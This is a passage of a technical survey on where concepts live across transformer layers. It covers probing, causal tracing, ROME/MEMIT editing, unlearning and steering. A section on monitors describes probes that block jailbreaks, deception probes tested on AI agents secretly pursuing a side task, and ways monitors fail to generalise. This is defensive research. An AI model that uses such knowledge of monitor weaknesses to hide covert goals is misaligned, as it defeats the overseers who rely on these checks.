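Probes found phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing would (about 59%), yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removal (0.09). But six properties is a small sample, and the removals differed enormously in size. The largest removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, which leaves very little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance.

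They also removed part-of-speech information at each earlier layer. When the word to predict was hidden, the removal hurt BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read parts of speech accurately only in the later layers. When the word was visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, and the removal hurt most at layer 11, where prediction accuracy fell by 41 points. The layers where removing parts of speech mattered most therefore depended on whether the word was hidden. Neither result fits easily with the usual order of tasks in BERT, in which parts of speech come first.

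Phrase boundaries mattered somewhat in the middle layers when the word was hidden, so BERT may use them there but no longer use them by the final layer.

If removing a concept at an early layer has little effect, that may just mean later layers rebuilt the concept from what was left. When the model could see the word and information about its part of speech was removed at one of the first seven layers, probes could largely read the part of speech again in later layers, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

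Newer work finds the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses, but also shows that the probe's direction can be wrong when the layer is right. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) studies whether models keep track of the understood subject of a verb, such as who will leave in "Ann promised Bob to leave". Pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not change the model's answer at any strength. Replacing the whole activation with one from another sentence did, but only at certain layers. A researcher who tried only the probe's direction would have concluded that those layers didn't matter.

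*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces part of the problem to how researchers train probes. Without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, probes tend to learn directions that predict the concept well but fail when used for interventions. The paper's test on Llama-2-7B uses two prompts, about people born in the 1920s and the 1980s. It moves one prompt's activation along the probe's direction until it matches the other's, then checks whether the model's expected birth decade shifts accordingly. The change is no larger than the difference between two real prompts, so an unnatural activation is unlikely to explain a failure.

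### A concept detectable at every depth

If a concept were equally readable at every layer, probe curves would not help us choose one. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) report in *The Signs Were Always There* that 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, were close to equally readable across the layers of four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model one token at a time and recorded only whether each entry of the residual stream was positive or negative.

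For a given entry, let p be the share of the concept's tokens for which it is positive, and q the same share among all other tokens. Its score is

score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

An entry that is positive for 90% of animal words and 20% of other words scores 0.85. With thousands of entries to choose from, the best one will score fairly well by luck, so the chance level is about 0.63 to 0.65 rather than 0.5. The best entry for each concept averaged between 0.85 and 0.92 at every layer of every model. At every depth, 98–100% of concepts passed the threshold of 0.75.

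Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that "no layer search is required", which may be true for recognising isolated words. Each "concept" in their study is a list of about 50 tokens, and the token's identity is available before the first layer runs. In two of the models, all 175 concepts already passed the test in the token vectors, and in the other two about 95% or more did. The flat curve shows that information about the kind of word remains present at every layer. It doesn't show that every layer computes the concept, or that "the city of Paris is not in Australia" is as easy to judge at layer 2 as at layer 20.

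Training matters, since at most 11 of the 175 concepts passed in untrained copies of the models. The concepts also partly carry over to running text. For ambiguous words such as "seal", the detector scored the word higher in the right sense in 69–83% of cases, against 50% for guessing. But this test is harder than the one that produced the flat curve.

The same paper also counts the concepts that can be discovered at each layer without any lists, and this number does change with depth. Starting from a seed word such as "France", the method finds the tokens with the most similar patterns of signs and splits them into groups, in this case capitals and neighbouring countries. It keeps groups that are more uniform than chance would produce. With the same seed words at every layer, the count was high near the input, fell to its lowest point at 22–33% of depth in all four models, and then recovered.

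This measures how finely a layer sorts words into groups, so it can fall while detection stays high. For example, if the patterns for "Paris" and "Spain" become more alike, the method may find one group instead of two. Each list would still stand out from the rest of the vocabulary, which is all that detection requires. The low point is therefore a poor reason to avoid those layers when monitoring for a known concept, though it may be a good reason to search other layers for unknown ones.

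Neither count shows what the model uses. When Nalagatla and colleagues reversed the signs that identified a concept, the model became less likely to produce the concept's words, but strengthening those signs did not make it more likely to produce them. To induce a concept, they had to use a different set of entries, almost unrelated to the ones best for detection (rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11).

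### One layer or several in a monitor

A monitor can be useful without following the model's own reasoning, but it has to work on inputs unlike its training data. If nobody knows which layer will give accurate readings on those inputs, the obvious hedge is to read several layers.

The strongest case for probing many layers together comes from a system Anthropic built to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. They tested it on about 7,000 attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, all by people whose attempts were not in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes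 that read fewer layers consistently let through more.

Extra layers cost very little. A linear probe needs about two operations per number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, which they give as 46 layers with vectors of length 4,096, takes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A single-layer probe would take about 8,000. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many as the all-layer probe. In the version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe ran on every conversation and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) points out that these savings depend on reading the activations while the model is running anyway, and disappear if one has to replay the text through another model to get them.

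Other comparisons differ on how much combining layers helps. For hallucination detection, *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports that combining layers beat the best single layer by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) also found an improvement in all nine of its comparisons, but AUROC rose by only 0.0004 to 0.0086. The layers next to the best one scored almost as well in that paper, so they probably added little.

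*ForeSight* (2026), which predicts early whether a response will be harmful, has the largest gain. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 73.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 59.9 for the "best" single layer. But a probe on the last layer scored 60.9, higher than the supposed best layer on these tests. ForeSight also selects a small set of features from the layers it reads, which may account for some of the gain.

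Reading more layers can also make a monitor worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on all layers did about as well as one on a single layer, fixed in advance at 80% of depth. With a small nonlinear probe, the single layer did better on both datasets. A probe that reads every layer has many more weights to fit, and may pick up more accidental patterns. Sometimes the choice of layer makes little difference. *D²-Monitor* (2026) probed a language model that writes by gradually refining a whole passage, and found that F1 varied by only about half a point across four layers in the middle and later parts of the network.

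How a monitor combines its layers may matter too. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 mostly artificial transcripts, about half of them containing a lie. All four read six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents secretly pursuing a side task, a setting quite unlike the training data. On Kimi K3, averaging separate linear probes, one per layer, gave an AUROC of 0.89, while two designs that processed the layers together reached 0.98. Those two designs also read many tokens instead of one, so the gain can't be attributed only to processing the layers together. On the other large models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of each other. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible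 actions.

### High test scores that don't carry over

A single-layer monitor can score well on its test and fail in use if the test contains the same shortcut as the training data. Tested only on plain statements about cities, Poulis and colleagues' probe at layer 4 would look as good as one from the middle of the network. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that every probe it trained on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth or lie it had seen in training. But one probe, trained on lies in a setting where the model was expected to lie, scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that hallucination detectors also rely on cues specific to one task or dataset.

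Adding layers doesn't remove this problem. If an all-layer probe is trained only on plain statements about cities, the early signal fits its data as well as the general truth signal in the middle layers does, so the probe needs examples that separate the two. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that a probe trained on every kind of truth and lie in the study did well on all of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer did.

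The choice of layer still matters once the data are good enough to reveal the shortcut. On negated statements, the probe at layer 4 failed at every threshold, but moving it to the middle of the network fixed the problem without new training data.

### Comparing the two curves

Researchers can test whether the layer a probe reads best is also the layer the model uses by intervening at every layer on the same inputs and plotting the effect next to the probe's accuracy. The few studies that do this have conflicting results.

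*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that handles text, sound and images. Probe accuracy rose steadily to a peak at layer 27, while steering worked best at layer 20 and had little effect near the first and last layers. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the probing and intervention curves for speakers' sex in Whisper, a speech-recognition model, had a correlation of 0.004 across layers, with peaks at layers 9 and 23. For speakers' age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64, with peaks at layers 13 and 12. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* also found one match and one mismatch. In Chameleon-7B, intervening worked best at layer 5, and a probe restricted to the direction of that intervention could read the task perfectly. In BAGEL, the equivalent probe was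 informative, but intervening along its direction had no reliable effect.

However, the location of the peaks can be a misleading summary. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* used a rule, fixed in advance, that counted the curves as different if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. In the invented six-layer model, the probing and patching curves have a correlation of 0.57 and both peak after layers 3 and 4, so they agree by this rule. The most useful information is the difference between them after layer 5, where the probe still scores 93% but patching has stopped working. This shows that layer 5 was the last layer to use the concept.

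For a fair comparison, both curves must come from the same sentences and token position, since BERT's most important layer moved when the word was hidden. The probe needs its usual words-only baseline and examples that expose shortcuts, and the intervention needs a control of the same size in a random direction. If changing the activation along the probe's direction has no effect, patching the whole activation can show whether the layer was wrong or only the direction. Intervening on a few neighbouring layers together also helps, because later layers sometimes undo a change to one. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one layer faded within a few layers, even though probes did about as well there as anywhere, while the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted to the output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* handles this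 by choosing one layer for detection and, separately, a block of five for steering.

If both curves are high over the same band of layers, and the intervention's effect drops after it, a researcher has good evidence that the model uses the concept there, and any layer in the band is a reasonable place to read it. If the probe's curve is flat and the intervention's is not, only the intervention is evidence of where the model uses the concept. Intervening at every layer takes far more compute than running a probe, so researchers may have to test only a few layers. Those should include some beyond the probe's peak, because the drop is easy to miss otherwise.

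## Whether knowing where a fact is stored tells you where to edit it

Correcting a fact in a model requires choosing a layer to edit. The best-known editing methods first use causal tracing to find the layers that carry the fact, then change the weights there. The rationale is that changing the weights that hold a fact should replace it. But when researchers compared tracing results with edit success fact by fact, they found almost no relationship.

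### How causal tracing works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the researcher records the activations at every token and layer, along with the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", hides which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run repeats the corrupted one but puts a clean activation back at one token and one layer. The layers above then continue as usual. The gain is called the indirect effect:

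indirect effect = P(answer, with one activation restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where restoring the activations recovers the answer. In GPT-2 XL, averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoration also worked in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, as expected, because the model predicts the answer from that position.

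Restoring the stream also brings back what earlier layers wrote, so Meng and colleagues separately restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. They then restored the stream while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers still did, so the MLP blocks in between must contribute something necessary for the answer.

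The location is less precise than a single peak suggests. Restoring one block's output rarely recovers much by itself, so researchers usually restore about ten neighbouring layers together, which is about a fifth of the network in GPT-2 XL.

### ROME and the key-value memory

To test whether these MLP blocks store facts, Meng and colleagues built ROME, which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix. ROME treats W, the second of the two matrices in an MLP block, as a memory. Its input vector is a key k, which identifies the subject, and its output vector is a value v, which holds properties of the subject. If the columns of K are the existing keys and the columns of V are their values, then WK ≈ V.

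An edit should make W return a new value v\* for the subject's key k\* while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. The solution is

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C = KKᵀ records which directions the existing keys use most, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the output moves by this fraction of the correction:

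(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

An invented example with two coordinates shows what C does. Suppose k\* is (1, 1) and another subject's key is (1, 0). If keys used both coordinates equally, the other subject would receive half of the correction. If keys are typically three times as large in the first coordinate as in the second, C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The edit then depends mostly on the second coordinate, so the other subject receives only a tenth of the correction.

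ROME gets k\* by placing the subject after various short random texts and averaging the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. It uses gradient descent to search for v\*, an output that makes the model give the new answer. A second term in the search keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model describes the Space Needle as. The search looks for any output that works *from the chosen layer*, regardless of what that layer normally does.

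Meng and colleagues chose a middle layer because tracing pointed to the middle MLP blocks. They then tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over best to reworded prompts around layer 18, close to the traced peak. On CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 100% of direct prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing.

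They conjectured, however, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, not that each fact has its own layer.

### Spreading the edit over several layers

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends ROME to thousands of facts and several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, tracing picked out layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first searches for a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream h after layer 8, the last of the range. It then edits the six layers in order. Layer l is responsible for this part of the remaining gap:

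(z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

Layer 3 therefore takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 takes the rest. If every edit works exactly as planned, the six contributions are equal. MEMIT measures the gap again after each layer because every edit changes what the later layers receive.

Within a layer, it inserts all the facts at once. If K₁ holds their keys and R the changes required in their values, then

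ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME edited the facts one after another. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing more layers, because the two methods also solve different problems. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the matrix to return each new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total squared error, which lets it edit a batch of facts together.

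### A test on 652 facts

In the ROME paper's sweep, edits worked best on average in roughly the layers where the average tracing effect was largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether this relationship also holds for individual facts. If it does, and the tracing effect peaks at layer 6 for one fact and layer 18 for another, an edit at layer 6 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

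They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one. Many facts peaked outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example at layers 1–3 or 16–20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. Their main measure was the rewrite score, which is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

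The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the scores from all layers. R² is the share of the variation a regression accounts for.

| What the regression uses | R² for the rewrite score |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

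The second row mostly reflects one bad choice of layer, the last, rather than a general need to choose the layer carefully. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Averages between 96% and 100% can have a variance of at most 0.02², or 0.0004. The reported errors imply a total variance of about 0.10, of which 0.095 is between layers. The last layer must therefore account for over 99% of the layer effect, with an average score close to zero.

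There is a simple reason for ROME to fail there. It changes the output at the last token of the subject, and only attention can carry that change to the final token, where the model answers. After the last layer, there is no attention left to do so. The R² of 0.947 is therefore mainly a measure of this obstacle. From layer 1 to layer 25, ROME could write a new answer almost anywhere. (Hase and colleagues did not test layers 26 and 27.)

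High scores also leave little variation for tracing to explain. The average at layer 6 is 99%, so even a perfect map of where the model stores facts could hardly improve the result. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test, because the choice of layer explains only 27.9% of their variation. Adding the tracing effect raises this to 30.3%. Localisation was also of little use in tests with GPT-2 XL, with the ZsRE dataset of short questions, and with a different method that sets activations to zero. Nor did tracing help for the roughly 10% of facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

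### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing identifies what restores an old answer, while ROME inserts a new one, so the mismatch might come from comparing different tasks. Hase and colleagues designed four more editing tasks to reduce this difference. They tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of constrained fine-tuning, which is ordinary training with a limit on how far the weights can move. The last column gives the largest improvement in R², across the four methods, from adding tracing results to a regression that already included the layer.

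| Task | What the edit should do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Produce a false answer | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer although noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

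Fact Forcing is the closest match to tracing, because it uses the same noisy input and has the same goal. It is also the only task where Hase and colleagues see a noticeable positive relationship, mainly with fine-tuning. They infer that the noisy input causes this, since changing the target answer or lowering its probability instead of raising it made little difference in the other tasks. Even for Fact Forcing, they found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer. The task also has little practical use, because there is little need for a model to name the right city for a building it can't identify.

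Tracing added almost nothing for Fact Erasure. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that facts are stored in particular places, because knowing where a fact is should help most with removing it.

### Why an edit works in the "wrong" layer

To explain this, Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a fact, and some of them happen to. Information about the subject builds up over many layers, and a strong enough edit to one layer can override what earlier and later layers contribute. The edit to layer 4 of the invented six-layer model works the same way.

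Their explanation puzzled them because it seems to require that layers be somewhat interchangeable, and they cite work on BERT as evidence that one can't rearrange a transformer's layers arbitrarily without great damage. But Meng and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that changing the order of layers has little effect, and base their conjecture about the middle layers partly on it. Later experiments by Lad and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues suggest that both readings are partly right, since small changes to the order of the middle layers did little harm and large ones did more.

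On this reading, the results on 652 facts support the conjecture in the ROME paper. If any middle layer can hold any fact, ROME should work in all of them, and it does. But tracing fails as a way to choose among those layers. It did help with other choices, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it pointed to the last token of the subject, where edits work best on average.

### Later tests

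Tracing may predict so little partly because its result for a single fact can change with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three wordings. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" led to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. For the Space Needle, a change of wording moved the traced layer from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, but someone editing a single layer would have to choose which wording's result to use.

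Tracing effects averaged over many facts are steadier, and editing methods still use them. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, selects the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. It describes storage in Qwen3-8B as "highly localized", with strong effects at layers 8 to 17 and a peak at layer 14. In OLMo2-7B, it finds a weaker effect spread over layers 8 to 14. A band of ten layers is only loosely local, and choosing a band for a whole model is much easier than choosing a layer for one fact. Datta and colleagues instead proposed their gradient method because tracing scores often fail to predict edit success.

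#### Models that fill in masked words

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tested whether average tracing effects predict the best band of layers to edit in masked diffusion models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using text on both sides. In two of them, LLaDA and Dream, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject token, as in ordinary language models.

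The researchers then moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through each network and compared its success at each position with the tracing effect there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect falls off after the early-to-middle layers, but edits still work in much later layers. A faulty tracing method is unlikely to be the cause, because two other localisation methods ranked Dream's layers almost the same way (both correlations with tracing were 0.98).

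The figure for LLaDA compares averages for groups of layers. It doesn't test whether tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact, so it doesn't contradict the results on GPT-J. Park and Jo themselves chose the layers for each model by a sweep.

Even in the right layers, edits could fail for reasons unrelated to depth. When the new answer was one token long, LLaDA produced it 92% of the time, but with four tokens the rate dropped to 27%. In LLaMA-3, a comparable ordinary model, it dropped only from 98% to 89%. The edit had been optimised for a row of blanks, but LLaDA also has to work from partly filled rows when it writes a longer answer. Optimising the edit for those rows as well raised the four-token rate to 73%, without changing which layers were edited.

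#### Spoken questions

The most favourable report is on a model that takes speech as input. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced facts through Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, which has an audio encoder followed by a language model. They added noise to the stretch of audio containing the subject and restored activations in windows of nine layers. They then edited the three highest-ranked layers in each part of the model, taking the key from either the first or the last word of the subject. The scores average success on direct prompts, reworded prompts and related facts that should stay the same.

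| Part of the model and word used | Top-ranked layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, first word | 71.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Audio encoder, last word | 71.1 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Language model, first word | 51.8 | 32.3 | 51.5 |
| Language model, last word | 56.5 | 57.6 | 63.9 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that tracing gives "actionable guidance" for choosing where to edit. But the top-ranked layer was the best of the three in two rows and the worst in the other two. The comparison also includes no layers that tracing ranked low, so it can't show that following the trace works better than ignoring it. The most useful result may be the large advantage of the audio encoder over the language model, which is more relevant to choosing between those two parts of the system than to choosing a layer.

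#### Toxic text

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, included random layers in their editing experiments. They collected 1,298 harmless-looking prompts that GPT-2 XL tends to continue with toxic text. Tracing pointed to the first six layers. They then used MEMIT-style edits to replace the toxic continuations with a polite refusal.

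| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |

Editing random layers removed far more toxic text than editing the traced layers, at almost the same perplexity. But Das and colleagues noticed that the models edited at random layers sometimes produced degenerate text, which a toxicity classifier may well count as harmless. When they had GPT-3.5 rate coherence on a sample of prompts, the models edited at the traced layers scored higher.

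Another test, on about 100 prompts, used deletion, which lowers the probability of the toxic word without supplying a replacement. Deleting at traced layers left slightly more toxic text than deleting at random layers among the first 15 (22.3% against 19.4%), but perplexity was much lower (102 against 126). Whether tracing helped therefore depends on how much fluency one would give up to reduce toxicity.

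### A successful edit is weak evidence of location

Researchers also reason in the other direction, taking an edit at one place that changes a behaviour as evidence that the behaviour is located there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case where this evidence is misleading even though it looks as strong as it could be.

They started from a well-known experiment that made a model more truthful by steering 16 of its attention heads, the parallel units in an attention block. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 heads. They trained a probe on each head to separate true from false answers, and kept the 16 with the highest accuracy. Adding each head's truthfulness direction to its output improved the model's answers, while doing the same with 16 random heads usually had little effect. The difference was highly significant, which would normally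 be enough to conclude that the probes had picked the right heads.

Wang and Veitch suspected that the steering method put the random heads at a disadvantage. It takes its direction from the same activations that the probes use, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor direction. They therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training a small weight change on pairs of true and false answers and allowing it to act only through those heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as editing all the heads, and editing 16 random heads often worked as well too.

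They then repeated the search with single heads. They picked 24 heads at random, and for five of them, changing that head alone worked about as well as changing every head. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

Suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 heads is responsible for truthfulness, and that editing it always works. If editing any other head also works five times in 24, or 21% of the time, then a success at one head raises the probability that it is the responsible one from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 214. If editing worked at every head, a success would not change the probability.

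The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness may be unusually easy to induce from many places. Wang and Veitch also found that the chosen heads did slightly better when the model ranked given answers instead of writing its own, so those heads may be special. But the argument also applies to ROME, which searches for a vector that produces the desired answer. Its success at layer 6 would be good evidence that layer 6 stores the fact only if the same search failed at layer 20, but in GPT-J the search rarely fails at any layer before the end.

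An edit therefore supports a claim about where a fact is stored only if it is compared with edits at other locations, optimised with equal effort. It also helps to ablate the edited location to test whether it is necessary for recalling the fact.

### When the direct answer changes but the knowledge doesn't

All these comparisons depend on what counts as a successful edit. The usual tests check the model's answers to the edited question, to rewordings of it, and to questions about some neighbouring facts. A model can pass them even if the edit doesn't carry over to other questions that involve the same fact. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

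In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues gave edited models a harder test, using multi-step questions whose answers should change because of the edit. For example, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also give a new answer when asked who the prime minister is married to. Models edited with the methods of the time recalled the edited facts well but failed badly on these questions.

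Depth could explain why an edit can fail on a two-step question, since models tend to work on the second step in later layers. Suppose an editor uses ROME at layer 6 to give John Lennon a different spouse. The edit responds to the key that layer 6 receives at the token "Lennon". That token never appears in "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". If the model doesn't identify the performer as Lennon until layer 10, layer 6 has already run without receiving the key. A later layer may then retrieve "Yoko Ono" from its own parameters, which the edit did not change.

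Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* that models relied on shallow MLP layers to retrieve a fact when the question named its subject. When models had to infer the subject, they tended to retrieve the fact from deeper MLP layers. Editing both shallow and deep layers considerably improved answers to multi-step questions. The method also used multi-step prompts to construct the edits, so part of the improvement may come from those prompts rather than from editing more layers.

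This weakens the conclusion that editing almost any layer will work. Hase and colleagues found scores above 96% on direct questions from layer 1 to layer 25, but those scores don't show whether a second copy of the fact remains at another depth. Editing a single layer may be enough for the direct question even if that layer is too early for the two-step one. If the model writes out "John Lennon" before answering, the edited layer receives an input close to its key, so an edit that fails in a single pass may succeed when the model reasons in writing.

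### Removing knowledge for good

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. It needs a stricter test than editing because someone may try to recover the knowledge by asking in a different format or by briefly training the model on related material. An edit that only keeps the model from reaching the answer, like the one to layer 4 of the six-layer model, can pass an ordinary test but fail the stricter one.

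Localisation worked better in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which compared ways of selecting which components to train when removing or changing facts. Some methods select components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does. The researchers' preferred method instead selected the MLP layers that look up a subject's attributes. Restricting the changes to those layers made the removal hold up better when the format of the question changed, made the facts harder for the model to relearn, and caused fewer side effects.

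This is consistent with the failure of tracing in the Fact Erasure task, because the two experiments measured different things. Hase and colleagues measured how far the probability of the true answer fell on a given prompt, and edits at many layers can lower it. Guo and colleagues measured whether the fact came back. They also looked for something more specific than "layers that affect the answer", so their result supports careful analysis of a mechanism more than tracing.

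The advantage may not extend to every kind of localisation. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on methods that restrict unlearning to selected parameters. They found that effective unlearning doesn't depend on a strictly determined set of parameters, which challenges the assumption behind those methods. Both this result and that of Guo and colleagues could be right, because Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied individual parameters chosen by attribution scores, whereas Guo and colleagues chose whole components with a known role.

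An editor who wants lasting removal has to compare layers by trying to recover the old answer after each edit, with the same amount of retraining each time and with random layers as a control. A low probability for the old answer isn't enough, because by that measure layer 4 of the six-layer model would be a perfect place to unlearn negation.

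## Whether steering or removing a concept depends on the layer

Like a ROME edit, steering relies largely on later layers for its effect. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe can read a "cheerful" direction equally well at all of them. Adding that direction at layer 10 leaves 22 layers to act on it, for example by moving the next sentence towards a happier topic. Adding it at layer 31 may still make the word "happy" more likely, but with only one layer left, it can't change much of the computation.

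Steering at a very early layer can also go wrong, because many later layers can alter the change or respond to it in unintended ways. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) tested concepts such as joy and optimism at an early, a middle and a late layer, and found early-layer steering more erratic. So even if a concept is present at every layer, steering will probably work best between the earliest and latest layers.

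### Depth and dose

The residual stream also tends to grow as layers add to it. In GPT-2 XL, it lengthens by an average of about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. Each block normalises the stream before reading it, so the effect of a push depends on its size relative to the stream. A push of length 10 is 50% of a stream of length 20 but only 12.5% of a stream of length 80, where reaching 50% would take a push of length 40. If a researcher uses length 10 at every layer, the deeper layer will look harder to steer even if both would respond equally to the same relative push.

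A sweep at fixed strength therefore confuses depth with dose. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling each push to the activation it changes:

x′ = x + α ‖x‖ v̂

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and v̂ is the concept direction scaled to length 1. With α = 0.1, the added vector is 10% as long as x at every layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps the usual coefficients but reports this relative strength next to them.

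Steering strength can be measured against the length of the residual stream or against the average difference between inputs with and without the concept. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses a direction for fear to steer a model that handles images and text. At layers 22–24, the stream was about 244 to 391 long, but the average difference between emotional and neutral inputs was only 33 to 59. A push as long as the stream would have been about seven times that difference, and the paper predicts that it would produce garbled text. Two layers steered at the same strength by one measure can therefore be steered at different strengths by the other.

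*Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of dose and depth afterwards. Its method became useless at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model, where the stream's length was about 188, compared with 75 at layer 22. The paper attributes this to the dose, because its coefficients scale with that length and so pushed 2.5 times harder. But the push stayed the same fraction of the stream's length, so the problem may instead have been the layer's position at 92% of the model's depth.

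Steering strength affects how many layers seem to work. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time, then asked them to pick their current emotion from seven options. The table shows at how many of the 88 layers the target emotion beat every other option.

| Emotion | Strength 1 | Strength 8 | Strength 20 | Strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
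| Anger | 20 | 14 | 23 | 29 |
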